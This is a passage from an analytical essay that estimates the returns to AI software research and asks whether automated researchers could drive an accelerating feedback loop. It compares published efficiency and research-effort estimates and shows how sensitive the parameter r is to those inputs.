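The time AI agents spend running is a poor guide to the share of a company's research labour they supply. In August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every working day of human labour. If an agent-day were worth a researcher-day, AI would have supplied 76% of the research labour, and r would have to exceed 1.32. But people still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If an agent-day were worth a tenth of a researcher-day, AI's share would be 24%, and r would have to exceed 4.2. OpenAI has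 not published a conversion rate between agent-days and researcher-days.

### A costly start and a cheap start

Suppose r = 1.2 and λ = 1, so that β = 0.83, and the company has 1,000 human researchers. It can run 100 AI equivalents in the costly start and 10,000 in the cheap start. The table shows both cases as efficiency rises, with the pace of progress (the growth rate of efficiency) measured relative to each case's starting pace.

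| Efficiency gain | Costly start: AI equivalents | AI share | Pace | Cheap start: AI equivalents | AI share | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9% | 100% | 10,000 | 91% | 100% |
| 2 | 200 | 17% | 61% | 20,000 | 95% | 107% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 50% | 27% | 100,000 | 99% | 135% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 83% | 21% | 500,000 | 99.8% | 175% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 99% | 29% | 10 million | 99.99% | 288% |

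The cheap start is already above the 83% threshold, so progress accelerates at once. In the costly start, the first doubling of efficiency adds the equivalent of only 100 researchers to a workforce of 1,100, while the next improvements become 78% harder to find. The pace of progress keeps falling until efficiency has risen 50-fold, when it is about a fifth of its initial level.

If the initial pace would double efficiency in six months, this 50-fold gain takes almost nine years. Without the copies, the 1,000 people would need about 24 years. A company with the same staff and AI researchers that are cheap to run from the start begins ten times as fast and makes the same gain in under three months.

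That tenfold head start depends on λ = 1. With λ = 0.5, ten times the workforce gives about 3.2 times the pace. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also considers stricter limits on working in parallel, which could prevent an explosion. A lower λ also makes the slowdown milder. With λ = 0.5, the pace in the costly start falls to 46% of its initial value instead of 21%, though the threshold stays at 83% if r is unchanged.

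After the turning point, the recovery is slow because r is only slightly above one. With the costly start, research regains its initial pace only after efficiency has risen about 1.8 million-fold, so an observer could easily mistake this case for a fizzle. With r = 2, by contrast, acceleration begins after a tenfold gain in efficiency, and the pace never falls below 57% of its initial value and fully recovers after a hundredfold gain.

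### Getting through the early stretch

Real companies add staff and hardware, and either can prevent the slowdown. To keep the pace constant through the first doubling of efficiency, the company whose first AI researchers are expensive to run needs a total of 1,960 researcher-equivalents. Its AI copies supply 200 of them, so its human staff would have to grow from 1,000 to 1,760. By the third doubling, it would need a human staff of more than 5,400. That hiring would sustain progress, but AI would still supply only 13% of the researcher-equivalents, so the company would depend on hiring about as much as before.

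Adding compute to run the automated researchers works better because it also raises the AI share. To hold the pace constant without hiring anyone, the company has to increase this compute 4.8-fold during the first doubling of efficiency, but only 6.5-fold in total. By the time it reaches that total, efficiency has risen 7.7-fold, the company has 5,000 AI equivalents, and the loop can accelerate without more hardware.

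A 6.5-fold increase is feasible for a leading company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and at that rate a 6.5-fold increase takes about 16 months. A company can also move chips from other uses. Dean forecasts that the share of compute that runs automated researchers will rise from 1% in 2024 to 6% in 2027, which would multiply their number by six even if the company bought no chips. The hardest part is the beginning, when compute has to grow several times faster than efficiency.

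A high running cost delays the loop and makes its early progress depend on more chips or staff, but it doesn't change the long-run condition. As efficiency rises on fixed hardware, the AI share approaches 100% and the required r approaches one, whatever c was at the start.

This conclusion assumes that r stays constant, which matters more when the first automated researchers are expensive to run. With fixed staff and hardware, the company in the example needs a 50-fold efficiency gain before acceleration begins. If the best improvements run out and r falls below one before then, the loop never accelerates, although it would have accelerated for a time if the researchers had been cheap to run from the start. With the additional hardware, the company needs only a 7.7-fold gain, so more of the possible improvements remain when acceleration begins.

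## How fast is the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falling?

A company whose first automated researchers need a lot of compute to run has to wait for efficiency to rise several-fold before the loop speeds up. The wait depends on how fast inference efficiency grows, but most studies measure training efficiency. Researchers can estimate the training compute of many published models, but they usually have to infer running costs from prices.

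Developers have two main ways to use extra training compute to make models that need less compute to run. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Anson Ho (2026) of Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. In overtraining, they train a small model on much more data than would minimize the training compute needed for the same score. This uses more compute during training but reduces the compute needed each time the model is used. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute can reduce inference compute roughly tenfold.

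Distillation and overtraining both use extra training compute, the first to train a large teacher model and the second to train for longer. Part of any measured fall in the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance may therefore come from more training compute rather than better software.

### Running costs inferred from prices

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct estimate of inference efficiency. It multiplies the prices that providers charged per token between April 2024 and November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, so a model that reasons for longer counts as more expensive even if each token is cheap. It then estimates how fast the price of reaching a given score fell. Its largest sample is for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

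Prices include profit margins, which can shrink without any change in the software. To limit this problem, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computing. They also dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. Among the remaining models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Hardware of a given performance became about 30% cheaper each year, which explains a factor of 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 gives a yearly gain in inference efficiency of 3.22 times (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75), or a doubling about every seven months. On a competition mathematics test, the yearly gain was 3.28 times.

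The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. The figure of 3.22 comes from 35 price observations, which include a model only if no earlier model was both cheaper and better. With all 72 observations of open-weight models, the yearly factor is 0.85, meaning that efficiency fell slightly, although the interval (0.43 to 1.70) also allows for gains. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many developers optimise for other things, such as speed or abilities the test doesn't cover. The selected group is probably the better guide for the feedback loop, since a company would run its research on the most economical model it had. But the selection also builds in some improvement, because it excludes later models that were both more expensive and worse than an earlier one.

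They compare their result with measurements of energy use by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 after allowing for hardware, or about 1.8-fold a year. That rate is within the interval estimated from prices, but towards the lower end.

Some published figures are far higher. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on a test fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Those figures include the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They also use the price per token, so they miss the extra tokens that reasoning models need. And they start earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast.

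The rate of decline also depends heavily on the level of performance. Across all models, before any correction for hardware or margins, the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. If automated research follows the same pattern, the first AI researchers could be very expensive but quickly become affordable. However, the top range has only a short price history, and such a steep fall may not last.

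Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. A company that always runs its AI researchers on the newest model could end up with fewer copies of them, even while last year's level of ability gets cheaper. Whether that is a loss depends on how much better the new researchers are.

### Estimates of training efficiency

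For several years the standard figure came from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) had found a halving time of nine months for image classification (interval 4 to 25 months). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still takes its range of 2- to 6-fold a year from a 2024 study.

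Newer estimates are mostly higher and even less certain. Ho collected the estimates for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and found that their ranges extended from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. These estimates come from two kinds of method.

The simpler method is to pick a level of capability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Few models qualify, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, which would compound to about 240 million-fold in a year.

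The other method fits an equation that relates capability to compute and time. Ho's 2024 model did this, assuming that all developers had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The assumption looks wrong. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability differs by up to 61-fold because of developers' own technology, while the progress that all developers shared came to only 7.5-fold in total. Comparing an old model from one company with a new model from another may therefore measure the difference between the companies more than progress over time.

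Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured performance by the length of task that AI can complete instead of by a test score. They estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 3.6-fold a year (1.27 log points), with an interval from 2-fold to 37-fold.

Ho's own best guess is higher still, around 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It covers all of training, including the post-training that teaches a language model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Ho admits this guess might change from one day to the next. There is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend, so that part of the estimate is largely judgement.

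A gain of this kind doesn't translate directly into more copies. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but raised inference costs substantially. Putting Ho's tenfold rate into the equation for the number of copies would count that change as an increase in the workforce, even though its first effect was to use more compute per task.

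### Gains that appear only at larger scale

All of these estimates assume that an algorithmic improvement reduces compute by the same factor at every scale, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small training run would also halve it for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by training small models with older and newer methods, and found that the savings from the biggest improvement varied with the scale of the training run.

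That improvement was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute an LSTM did to reach a modest standard of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a stricter one. When the researchers extended both trends to the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, the advantage grew to 352-fold.

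A second improvement also depends on scale. In 2022, developers learned that they had been making their models too large for the amount of training data. Correcting the balance makes little difference in smaller runs, but cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale. The remaining improvements in the experiments were mostly small and had about the same effect at every scale. The gains also overlapped, so the changes together gave a 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM, rather than the 21.7-fold advantage predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

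The study accounts for a total gain in training efficiency of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold is independent of scale. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold, with the same scale-independent gain. A 2.6-fold gain over eleven years is 9% a year, or one doubling every eight years.

Even that may be too high. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, account for about a factor of two of it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of these designs was larger than twofold and kept growing with compute. But the 2.6-fold figure leaves out better training data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, because the published estimates for both are very uncertain. Including both at the high end of those estimates would raise the total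 to about 13-fold, or 26% a year.

When an improvement depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. If a company trained the same mixture-of-experts design with more compute each year, its training efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A historical trend can therefore show rapid algorithmic progress in years when the algorithms didn't change.

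The experiments were small, with models of at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the 2023 models to which the results apply. If the difference in slope between the two designs were 25% smaller, the total gain would be 485-fold, and if it were 25% larger, the gain would be 35,860-fold. Most of the gain would still depend on scale in either case, but the exact share is much less certain than the finding that scale matters.

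### Better data

The retraining experiments kept the training data constant, but most of the recent progress may have come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them. At a budget of 10^19 arithmetic operations, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

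They found that changing both together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. Every vintage used the same amount of compute, so this is one of the few measurements of something close to progress on fixed hardware. However, it covers only small models, public data and ten fairly easy tests. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps large models less, because those models have the capacity to learn from poorer text as well.

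Some gains from data may be specific to the benchmarks. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares the recent model Qwen3 with the older Llama 2. Qwen3's developers trained it on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Qwen3 reaches a given benchmark score with less compute partly because its training resembled the benchmark. Such a gain contributes to the feedback loop only if it carries over to AI research. Training data that cuts the compute needed to answer science questions to a third may not cut the compute needed to design experiments by as much.

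The table puts the main estimates on one scale, but their ranges are not all defined the same way. Ho's range is an 80% interval, the price-based range is a 90% interval, Patel and Han's range covers one standard deviation, and the range for the retraining total shows only the effect of changing the slope.

| Estimate | What it measures | Factor a year | Range | Log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
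| *The Price of Progress* | Inference, open-weight models | 3.22 | 1.54–6.75 | 1.17 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, language | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4 | 0.99 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training, images | 2.5 | 1.4–8 | 0.92 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Training, by length of task | 3.6 | 2–37 | 1.27 |
| Ho | All training, best guess | 10 | 2–50 | 2.30 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, total | Pretraining, compute growing | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 | 0.74 |
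| The same, scale-independent part | Pretraining, without data | 1.09 | not given | 0.09 |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining, small fixed scale | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 0.45 |

### What fixed hardware would give up

The historical rates come from a period when compute was growing rapidly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep up that growth for long. It would then lose the progress that comes from applying known methods at larger scales.

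Forethought estimated the size of this loss from an earlier version of the retraining results. Between 2017 and 2025, as compute grew, training efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. If every training run had been held at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, or 0.64 log points a year. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer. Without a change of that size, progress at a fixed scale would have been much slower.

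Inference efficiency may be affected in a similar way. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that most of the threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality comes from distillation, in which small models learn from ever larger and better teachers. If training compute stopped growing, the teachers could improve only through better software, and the small models would probably improve more slowly too. The essay, whose author is not a specialist in training language models, does not measure distillation's share. But the mechanism is plausible, so even the price-based estimate may be too high for a loop on fixed hardware.

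There is reason to expect a smaller loss. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they were planning such runs. Researchers who knew their compute would stay fixed might instead look for methods that get more out of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. The past record would then understate what they could achieve.

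Better data may also depend less on scale than better network designs do. Ho notes that capabilities kept improving over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Patel and Han cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could test many data improvements directly by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. If so, a larger workforce might speed up progress on data in particular.

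Forethought argues that the software feedback loop could progress faster than the record at older, well-explored scales suggests. If each increase in scale makes new algorithms worth using, a company that has just finished a large increase may have many untried ones available when the loop begins. No experiment has yet shown how many such algorithms there are, and they may be hard to find on fixed hardware. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances, with some small tests, which concluded that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important ones.

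The three estimates for a fixed training scale are 0.09, 0.45 and 0.64 log points a year, all below the usual historical figure of about one. They leave out post-training, where progress may have been fastest, so the true rate could be higher. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume that software would keep improving at its past rate after compute stopped growing.

### A pooled estimate

Tadepalli combined four of these sources into a single rate for use in a model of the loop. The price-based estimate gets half the weight, because it is the only one of the four that measures inference. The other half is split equally between the pretraining estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, the image-classification estimate and the scale-independent part of the retraining results:

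½ × 1.17 + ⅙ × (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09) = 0.92 log points a year

This is about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli gives a range from 0.42 to 2.02 log points, or from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

The figures of 0.99 and 0.09 both concern the training of language models between 2012 and 2023, but only the first includes the gains from growing compute. Their average is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't describe any one situation. A loop on fixed hardware would get hardly any of those gains, rather than the half that averaging implies, unless its researchers found methods that work better at the scale they already had.

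The pooled rate also depends on other choices. Replacing the 0.09 with Patel and Han's 0.45, which is higher because it includes the effect of better data, raises the pooled rate to 0.98. The price-based estimate gets half the weight. If the other half goes entirely to an estimate made at a fixed scale, the pooled rate is 0.81 with Patel and Han's figure and 0.63 with the scale-independent one. The price-based estimate has even more influence. Moving it from the bottom to the top of its 90% interval, with everything else unchanged, raises the pooled rate from 0.55 to 1.29.

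These differences matter because the estimates are close to the rate the loop needs to accelerate. The returns to software research equal the rate at which compute requirements fall divided by the growth rate of research effort, and the two rates have been similar.

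## How large are the measured returns to software research?

Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown almost as fast as software efficiency. OpenAI's headcount has risen by 0.85 log points a year since the company released ChatGPT in late 2022, and a wider count of AI laboratories gives about 140% a year, or 0.88 log points. Tadepalli uses 0.86, a factor of about 2.4 a year, as the growth rate of research effort. Dividing the pooled efficiency rate by it gives

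r = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

By this estimate, efficiency has doubled slightly more than once for each doubling of research effort, which is just enough for the loop to speed up. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, a range that includes both a loop that clearly dies out and one that accelerates quickly.

### Why dividing two growth rates gives r

Under Jones's law, efficiency grows at the rate θ × A^(−β) × E^λ. If efficiency grows at a steady g_A log points a year and effort at a steady g_E, that expression must stay constant. Each year, rising efficiency lowers its logarithm by β × g_A and rising effort raises it by λ × g_E. The two changes cancel only if β × g_A = λ × g_E, so

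r = λ/β = g_A ÷ g_E

Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and consider it good enough for rough estimates. They show that it still works under uneven growth if effort never falls and λ is large, but that it can mislead when λ is small. In a made-up case where λ and the true r are both 1, effort and efficiency have each grown by 0.10 log points a year for a long time. A hiring boom then raises effort growth to 0.86 log points a year. Over the next three years, efficiency grows by an average of only 0.29 log points a year, so the ratio is 0.34. Measured over six years, it is still only 0.59. The ratio is too low because efficiency depends on all the research done so far, and research from the boom takes years to dominate that total.

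Hiring at AI companies sped up sharply in late 2022, so this error could make recent estimates of r too low. After a hiring freeze, it would make estimates too high, because efficiency would keep rising for a while after effort stopped growing.

Steady growth also has a drawback, because the data can't show how much λ and β each contribute when effort and efficiency both rise smoothly. In American data for 1948 to 2014, the correlation between research effort and productivity is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, with this correlation, 67 yearly observations are worth only about three for separating the two exponents. The ratio r can still be estimated reasonably well.

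### The published estimates

Later work draws heavily on the 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues, which estimated r for five kinds of software. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) applied the same approach to language models. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adjusted the estimate for computer vision and got a median of 1.2. For comparison, the table includes the whole US economy, from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors (2020).

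| Field | Measure of research effort | r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | Publishing authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Publishing authors | 1.6 | includes 1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| SAT solvers | Publishing authors | 3.5 | includes 1 | Erdil and colleagues |
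| Linear programming | Publishing authors | 1.1 | includes 1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models | Published papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | Published papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI software, March 2025 | Several | none given | 1–4 | Forethought |
| AI software, August 2025 | Adjusted from vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |
| AI software, mainly inference | Staff at leading AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
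| American economy | Research spending ÷ wages | 0.32 | not given | Bloom and co-authors |

The ranges for vision and language models are 90% intervals, and those for chess and Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals. Forethought's ranges are based largely on judgement. Only its August range is corrected for hardware growth over the same years.

The chess estimate rests on the best data. Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers can improve, and its developers estimate how many Elo points, the usual measure of chess strength, each new version gains. They have also measured how much stronger the program gets with more computing time. By these measurements, a gain of about 99 Elo points is equivalent to a doubling of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They had long data series for both efficiency and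 effort, so they could fit a statistical version of Jones's law instead of dividing two averages.

The estimate of r for Stockfish is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, a little more than one standard error below the threshold of one. If the error follows a normal distribution, r has about a 13% chance of being above one. Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than the others. The estimate also measures the right kind of efficiency for the loop, since a better version of Stockfish reaches the same strength with less computing time. However, chess programs differ greatly from language models. Testing also uses more computing time than researcher time, so an automated workforce would add research labor but wouldn't by itself increase the number of tests.

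For the other four fields, the researchers had a single figure for progress, the average growth rate of efficiency over several years. Jones's law has three unknown constants, and fitting it takes at least four observations of efficiency. They therefore used a Bayesian method, which starts from a broad spread of plausible values and adjusts it to fit the one growth rate and the number of authors publishing in the field. With so little data, the starting assumptions strongly influence the result, and nobody can check whether Jones's law fits the field. All four medians are above one, but none significantly.

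Two of the four figures also concern the wrong kind of efficiency for estimating how many copies of an AI the same hardware can run. The vision figure concerns training, and the reinforcement learning figure concerns how much practice a system needs to learn a task. The figures for SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits, are more relevant because progress there means faster answers. But their medians, 3.5 and 1.1, are too far apart to support a firm conclusion.

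Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for language models, 1.89, is the only one with a statistical interval entirely above one. They measured research effort by counting papers on language processing and deep learning. They also tried a measure based on staff and compute at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew by 0.85 log points a year and compute spending by 1.3. They gave compute a weight of about two thirds, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending, so combined effort grew by 1.15 log points a year. Training efficiency grew by about 1.1, which gives an r of 0.96. Counting staff alone would give 1.29. The estimate for the same technology therefore depends on what counts as research effort.

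The estimate for the American economy is much lower. An r of 0.32 means that doubling research effort raises productivity by 25%, whereas Tadepalli's 1.07 means that it roughly doubles software efficiency. Erdil and colleagues get 0.27 by dividing the growth rate of productivity (1.41% a year) by that of research effort (5.15%), and 0.25 by fitting the full model. They also found only weak evidence that research affects productivity. A test of the hypothesis that it has no effect gave a p-value of 0.13, too high to reject the hypothesis by the usual standard. The low estimate depends on assuming that research effort, measured as investment in intellectual property divided by the earnings of college-educated men, drives productivity.

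### How Forethought reaches 4, and then 1.2

Forethought's March 2025 range of 1 to 4 starts from the estimates for the five software fields above and a figure of about 4 for computer algorithms in general. That last figure summarises very uneven progress, as nearly half the families of algorithms hardly improved over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. Forethought gives vision the most weight because it is the closest of these fields to modern AI. It then argues that vision's figure of 1.4 is too low for AI as a whole, and allows a factor of up to two for improvements made after the main training run and another factor of about two for new capabilities. Applying both in full would give 5.6, which is above the top of Forethought's range. For fixed hardware, Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2.

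The August paper spells out a similar chain of adjustments step by step:

| Adjustment | Effect | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, training efficiency | starting point | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The largest training runs stop growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
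| Returns get worse before automation arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

For the last step, Forethought assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, and that software will have covered about three of the ten orders of magnitude to those limits by 2030. The upward steps multiply the starting value by almost three, and the downward steps slightly more than cancel this. The final value of 1.2 is close to the measured 1.4, but it depends on five judgements, and a 20% error in any one of the multipliers would either lower it to about one or below, or raise it well above one.

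### Do the upward adjustments apply to the number of copies?

The first upward adjustment applies when a company uses a gain in training efficiency to produce a better model. Forethought estimates that each doubling of training efficiency is then worth two doublings of the number of copies, based on small machine-learning experiments that suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5.

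But a better model of the same size takes as much compute to run as the old one, so the same chips can run only the same number of copies. To get more copies, the company must use the gain to train a smaller model that is as capable as the old one. According to Forethought, a fourfold gain in training efficiency then cuts the compute needed to run the model by a factor of two to four. At that rate, the 1.4 doublings measured for vision become 0.7 to 1.4 doublings in the number of copies, not 2.8. A company can split a gain between better copies and more copies, but can't use all of it for both.

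The first adjustment is therefore in the wrong direction for a loop that works only through the number of copies. It could still be right for a broader loop that also makes each copy a better researcher, if one doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of copies. Neither kind of evidence for that two-to-one ratio comes from AI systems doing research.

The second upward step is partly justified, because some techniques that developers apply after training make each copy cheaper to run. Developers can distil a large model into a small one, send easy tasks to smaller models, remove parameters, store numbers at lower precision, or save results that an agent would otherwise compute again. Other techniques, such as teaching a model to reason for longer, improve the answers but use more compute per task, which reduces the number of copies unless the better answers save enough work elsewhere.

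A large gain also doesn't imply a high r. A single technique that makes models five times cheaper to run raises r only if more research keeps finding others like it. Lowering precision, for example, has a clear limit, because a developer can halve a 16-bit number only four times before reaching a single bit. If the estimate includes gains from post-training, it should also include growth in the number of people working on post-training, most of whom are left out of a count of computer vision authors.

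In an appendix, Forethought estimates r for running costs alone. It starts with the vision estimate of 1.4, lowers it to about 1 to convert training efficiency into running costs, then raises it to between 1 and 2 to account for the cost-saving techniques. The price-based estimate of inference efficiency provides a separate check. Dividing its 1.17 log points a year by staff growth of 0.86 gives an r of 1.36, and the price estimate's 90% interval gives a range of 0.5 to 2.2. The price-based rate already includes distillation, lower precision and any other saving that providers passed on to customers, so it needs no further increase for post-training.

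Forethought's range of 1 to 2 leaves out the three downward steps in the table, which together multiply r by 0.3. Applying them gives 0.3 to 0.6, so a loop that added only copies would slow down. The two steps for fixed hardware are very uncertain, but there is no good reason to apply them only to the broad estimate. On Forethought's numbers, the case for an r above one on fixed hardware depends on counting gains in the researchers' ability as well as in their number.

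### How much depends on the two growth rates

Because r is a ratio of two growth rates, an error in either one carries over in full to r. The table combines five estimates of efficiency growth with three measures of effort. According to Tadepalli, research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23% a year, far more slowly than staff at the leading companies. The last column counts compute for experiments as well as staff, as Ho and Whitfill's second measure does.

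| Efficiency growth a year | Sector-wide staff (0.21) | Leading companies' staff (0.86) | Staff and experimental compute (1.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold, gains that don't depend on scale (0.09) | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1.57-fold, small models with better data (0.45) | 2.2 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2.5-fold, pooled rate (0.92) | 4.4 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| 3.2-fold, inference prices (1.17) | 5.7 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
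| 10-fold, Ho's guess for all training (2.30) | 11 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The results differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Even with staff growth fixed at 0.86, r ranges from 0.10 to 2.7. An r of 0.10 is a severe fizzle, in which a tenfold increase in cumulative research raises efficiency by only about a quarter, and an r of 2.7 is a fast explosion. Some cells deserve less weight because the tenfold rate includes the gains from reasoning models, which overstates r for the number of copies, and the rate of 1.09 leaves out better data.

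In Tadepalli's simulation, r is above one in 56% of draws. About 85% of the spread in r (measured as the variance of its logarithm) comes from the efficiency rate and 15% from the growth of effort. But the simulation limits the growth of effort to between 0.64 and 1.15 log points a year, a range that excludes the sector-wide figure. If academics and smaller companies contribute much of the progress, the growth of effort is far less certain than it is in the simulation.

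### Problems with the data

Ho and Whitfill doubt their own estimates for several reasons. One is that their measures of research effort leave out relevant work. A count of language-processing papers omits ideas from other fields. Language models use residual connections, for example, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much of their design to computer vision research. Adding all vision papers would not solve the problem, because most of them have nothing to do with language models. A count of OpenAI's staff similarly omits the academic research that OpenAI builds on.

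They think a broader measure would probably raise r, since academic staff and compute have grown more slowly than those of AI companies. Erdil and colleagues describe the same effect in any young field, where a narrow count starts from a low base and can grow much faster than a broad one. The counterargument is that ideas from outside the companies may matter less than they seem, because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of the largest models until a company with enough compute has tried them.

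Headcount is also a flawed measure of research effort because a total for all staff includes people who do no research and counts the thousandth researcher the same as the tenth. If companies hired their best people first, effort has grown more slowly than headcount, and the true r is higher than headcount-based estimates.

Counting AI assistance would instead lower the estimate of r. Tadepalli assumes that AI supplied only a small share of research over the period measured, which is reasonable for 2023 but less so for 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-days per human working day. If each agent-day were worth a tenth of a researcher-day, research labour would have been 31% larger than the human workforce alone. If that extra labour had built up within a single year, effort would have grown by 1.13 log points instead of 0.86, and the pooled efficiency rate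 would give an r of 0.81. Future estimates of r will be too high unless they count the agents' work as research effort.

The efficiency data usually consist of one average growth rate. Ho and Whitfill had to assume that software improved at a constant pace, although they suspect that reasoning models may have sped up progress. A single average can't show whether improvements were getting harder to find, which is what β is supposed to measure. It also can't distinguish Jones's law from another law that produces the same average.

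The data also cover different periods, as Tadepalli acknowledges. The staff figures start in late 2022, but the price data start in 2024 and the training estimates go back to 2012. If research staff grew more slowly in the 2010s than after ChatGPT, dividing an efficiency rate from the earlier period by recent staff growth makes r too low. Using only the price data avoids most of this mismatch, but the estimate is then based on a small sample.

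These errors don't all bias the estimates in the same direction, so they aren't a reason to simply move the estimates up or down. But the published intervals are too narrow, because each was calculated as if its measure of effort were correct.

### Experiments that could replace the proxies

Ho and Whitfill conclude that further statistical analysis of the same records would add little, and propose experiments instead. One experiment would train models on old and new datasets with the same algorithm, to measure how much software progress comes from better data. Patel and Han have since done this for small models and found that data contributed more than training recipes. If the result holds for large models, r will depend on whether automated researchers can keep improving data, for example by filtering it or by writing new problems for models to train on.

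A second experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improved the software. This would separate the effect of compute from the effect of hiring more researchers, which is hard to do with past records because the companies that hired the most researchers also bought the most chips. A third experiment would take algorithms that researchers developed in small training runs and test them in larger ones, to find out how much of the research needs large runs.

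Ho and Whitfill don't expect these experiments to settle the question. Only a few companies can afford to test an algorithm at the scale of the largest models, and accurate measurements can still be used in a flawed model. The experiments would also have to run long enough to show whether improvements get harder to find, since a short trial mostly measures λ, the immediate effect of more effort, and provides little information about β.

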